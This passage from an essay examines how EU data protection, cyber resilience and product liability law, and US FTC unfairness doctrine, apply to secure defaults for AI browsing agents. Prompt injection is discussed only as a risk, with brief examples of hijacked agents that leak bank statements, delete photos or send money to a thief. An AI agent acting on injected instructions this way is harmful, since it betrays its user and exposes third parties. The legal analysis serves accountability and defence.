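A default can also become less safe without the user changing it. *Enable or Disable Browse with Copilot in Microsoft Edge on Windows 11* reproduces Microsoft guidance that limited Copilot's actions to a list of approved sites. Microsoft's current guidance mentions only lists of blocked sites. If the reproduced version is older, as it appears to be, Microsoft has moved from allowing known sites to allowing most unknown ones. A vendor that widens access like this could keep existing users on the old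 setting until they choose the new one.

### What the law says

European data protection law has the most detailed definition of consent. Under Article 4 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count, and Article 7 requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. A permission that takes one click to give but a search through the settings to withdraw may not meet that standard.

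But these rules apply only when a company relies on consent as its legal basis for processing personal data. It can often rely on another basis, such as needing the data to provide a service the customer asked for. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk whichever basis the company uses, and the user's consent doesn't remove that duty. Article 25 requires the company to process, by default, only the personal data necessary for each purpose. An agent that could read a whole inbox to book a table would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

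The GDPR also protects the people who wrote the emails. It exempts a user who handles friends' messages for purely personal reasons, but not the company that provides the browser. A user's click can't count as their correspondents' consent, so the company needs another legal basis for processing the correspondents' data.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, deals with security more directly and lists browsers among its "important" products. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must sell products with a secure default configuration and, where the product's risk assessment makes this applicable, without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Only a business customer buying a tailor-made product can agree to waive the secure default. An ordinary user can't waive it by accepting the terms of service, though they may change the setting afterwards. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers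 have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours.

The Act doesn't say what a secure default is for an AI agent. It is also unclear how a ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities would apply to prompt injection, which every vendor knows about and none can fully remove. Regulators could treat each working attack as a vulnerability to fix, or they could ask whether the design limits the damage when an attack works. The second reading would put more pressure on vendors to set safer defaults.

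The new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and covers products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026. Article 15 prevents a company from using a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person, so a term that makes the user responsible for everything the agent does can't defeat a valid claim. Under the directive's introductory text, warnings alone can't make a defective product safe. A court can still reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, which might apply to someone who had turned off every safeguard.

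A victim of prompt injection may still get no compensation under the directive, because it covers only certain kinds of harm. These include physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Someone whose agent deleted their family photographs could have a claim, but someone whose agent sent their bank statements to a stranger probably wouldn't, since the directive doesn't cover a loss of privacy on its own. It doesn't cover purely financial losses either, so people whose agents sent money to a thief would have to rely on other laws.

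In the US, the Federal Trade Commission Act treats a business practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury. A vendor would argue that users could have avoided the harm, since it warned them about prompt injection and let them turn the agent off. The Commission could answer that users can't see an injection, can't judge how likely one is, and can't be expected to watch the agent when they use it so that they don't have to watch.

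In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court considered a website that let people create and send cheques without properly verifying that they controlled the bank account. Fraudsters used it to draw on strangers' accounts. The court held the company responsible for a practice that made the theft easy, even though the company hadn't stolen anything. It asked whether consumers had a free and informed choice, and many of the victims had never dealt with the website. People whose emails leak through someone else's agent are in much the same position. The vendor could still win under this test if the agent's benefits outweighed the harm.
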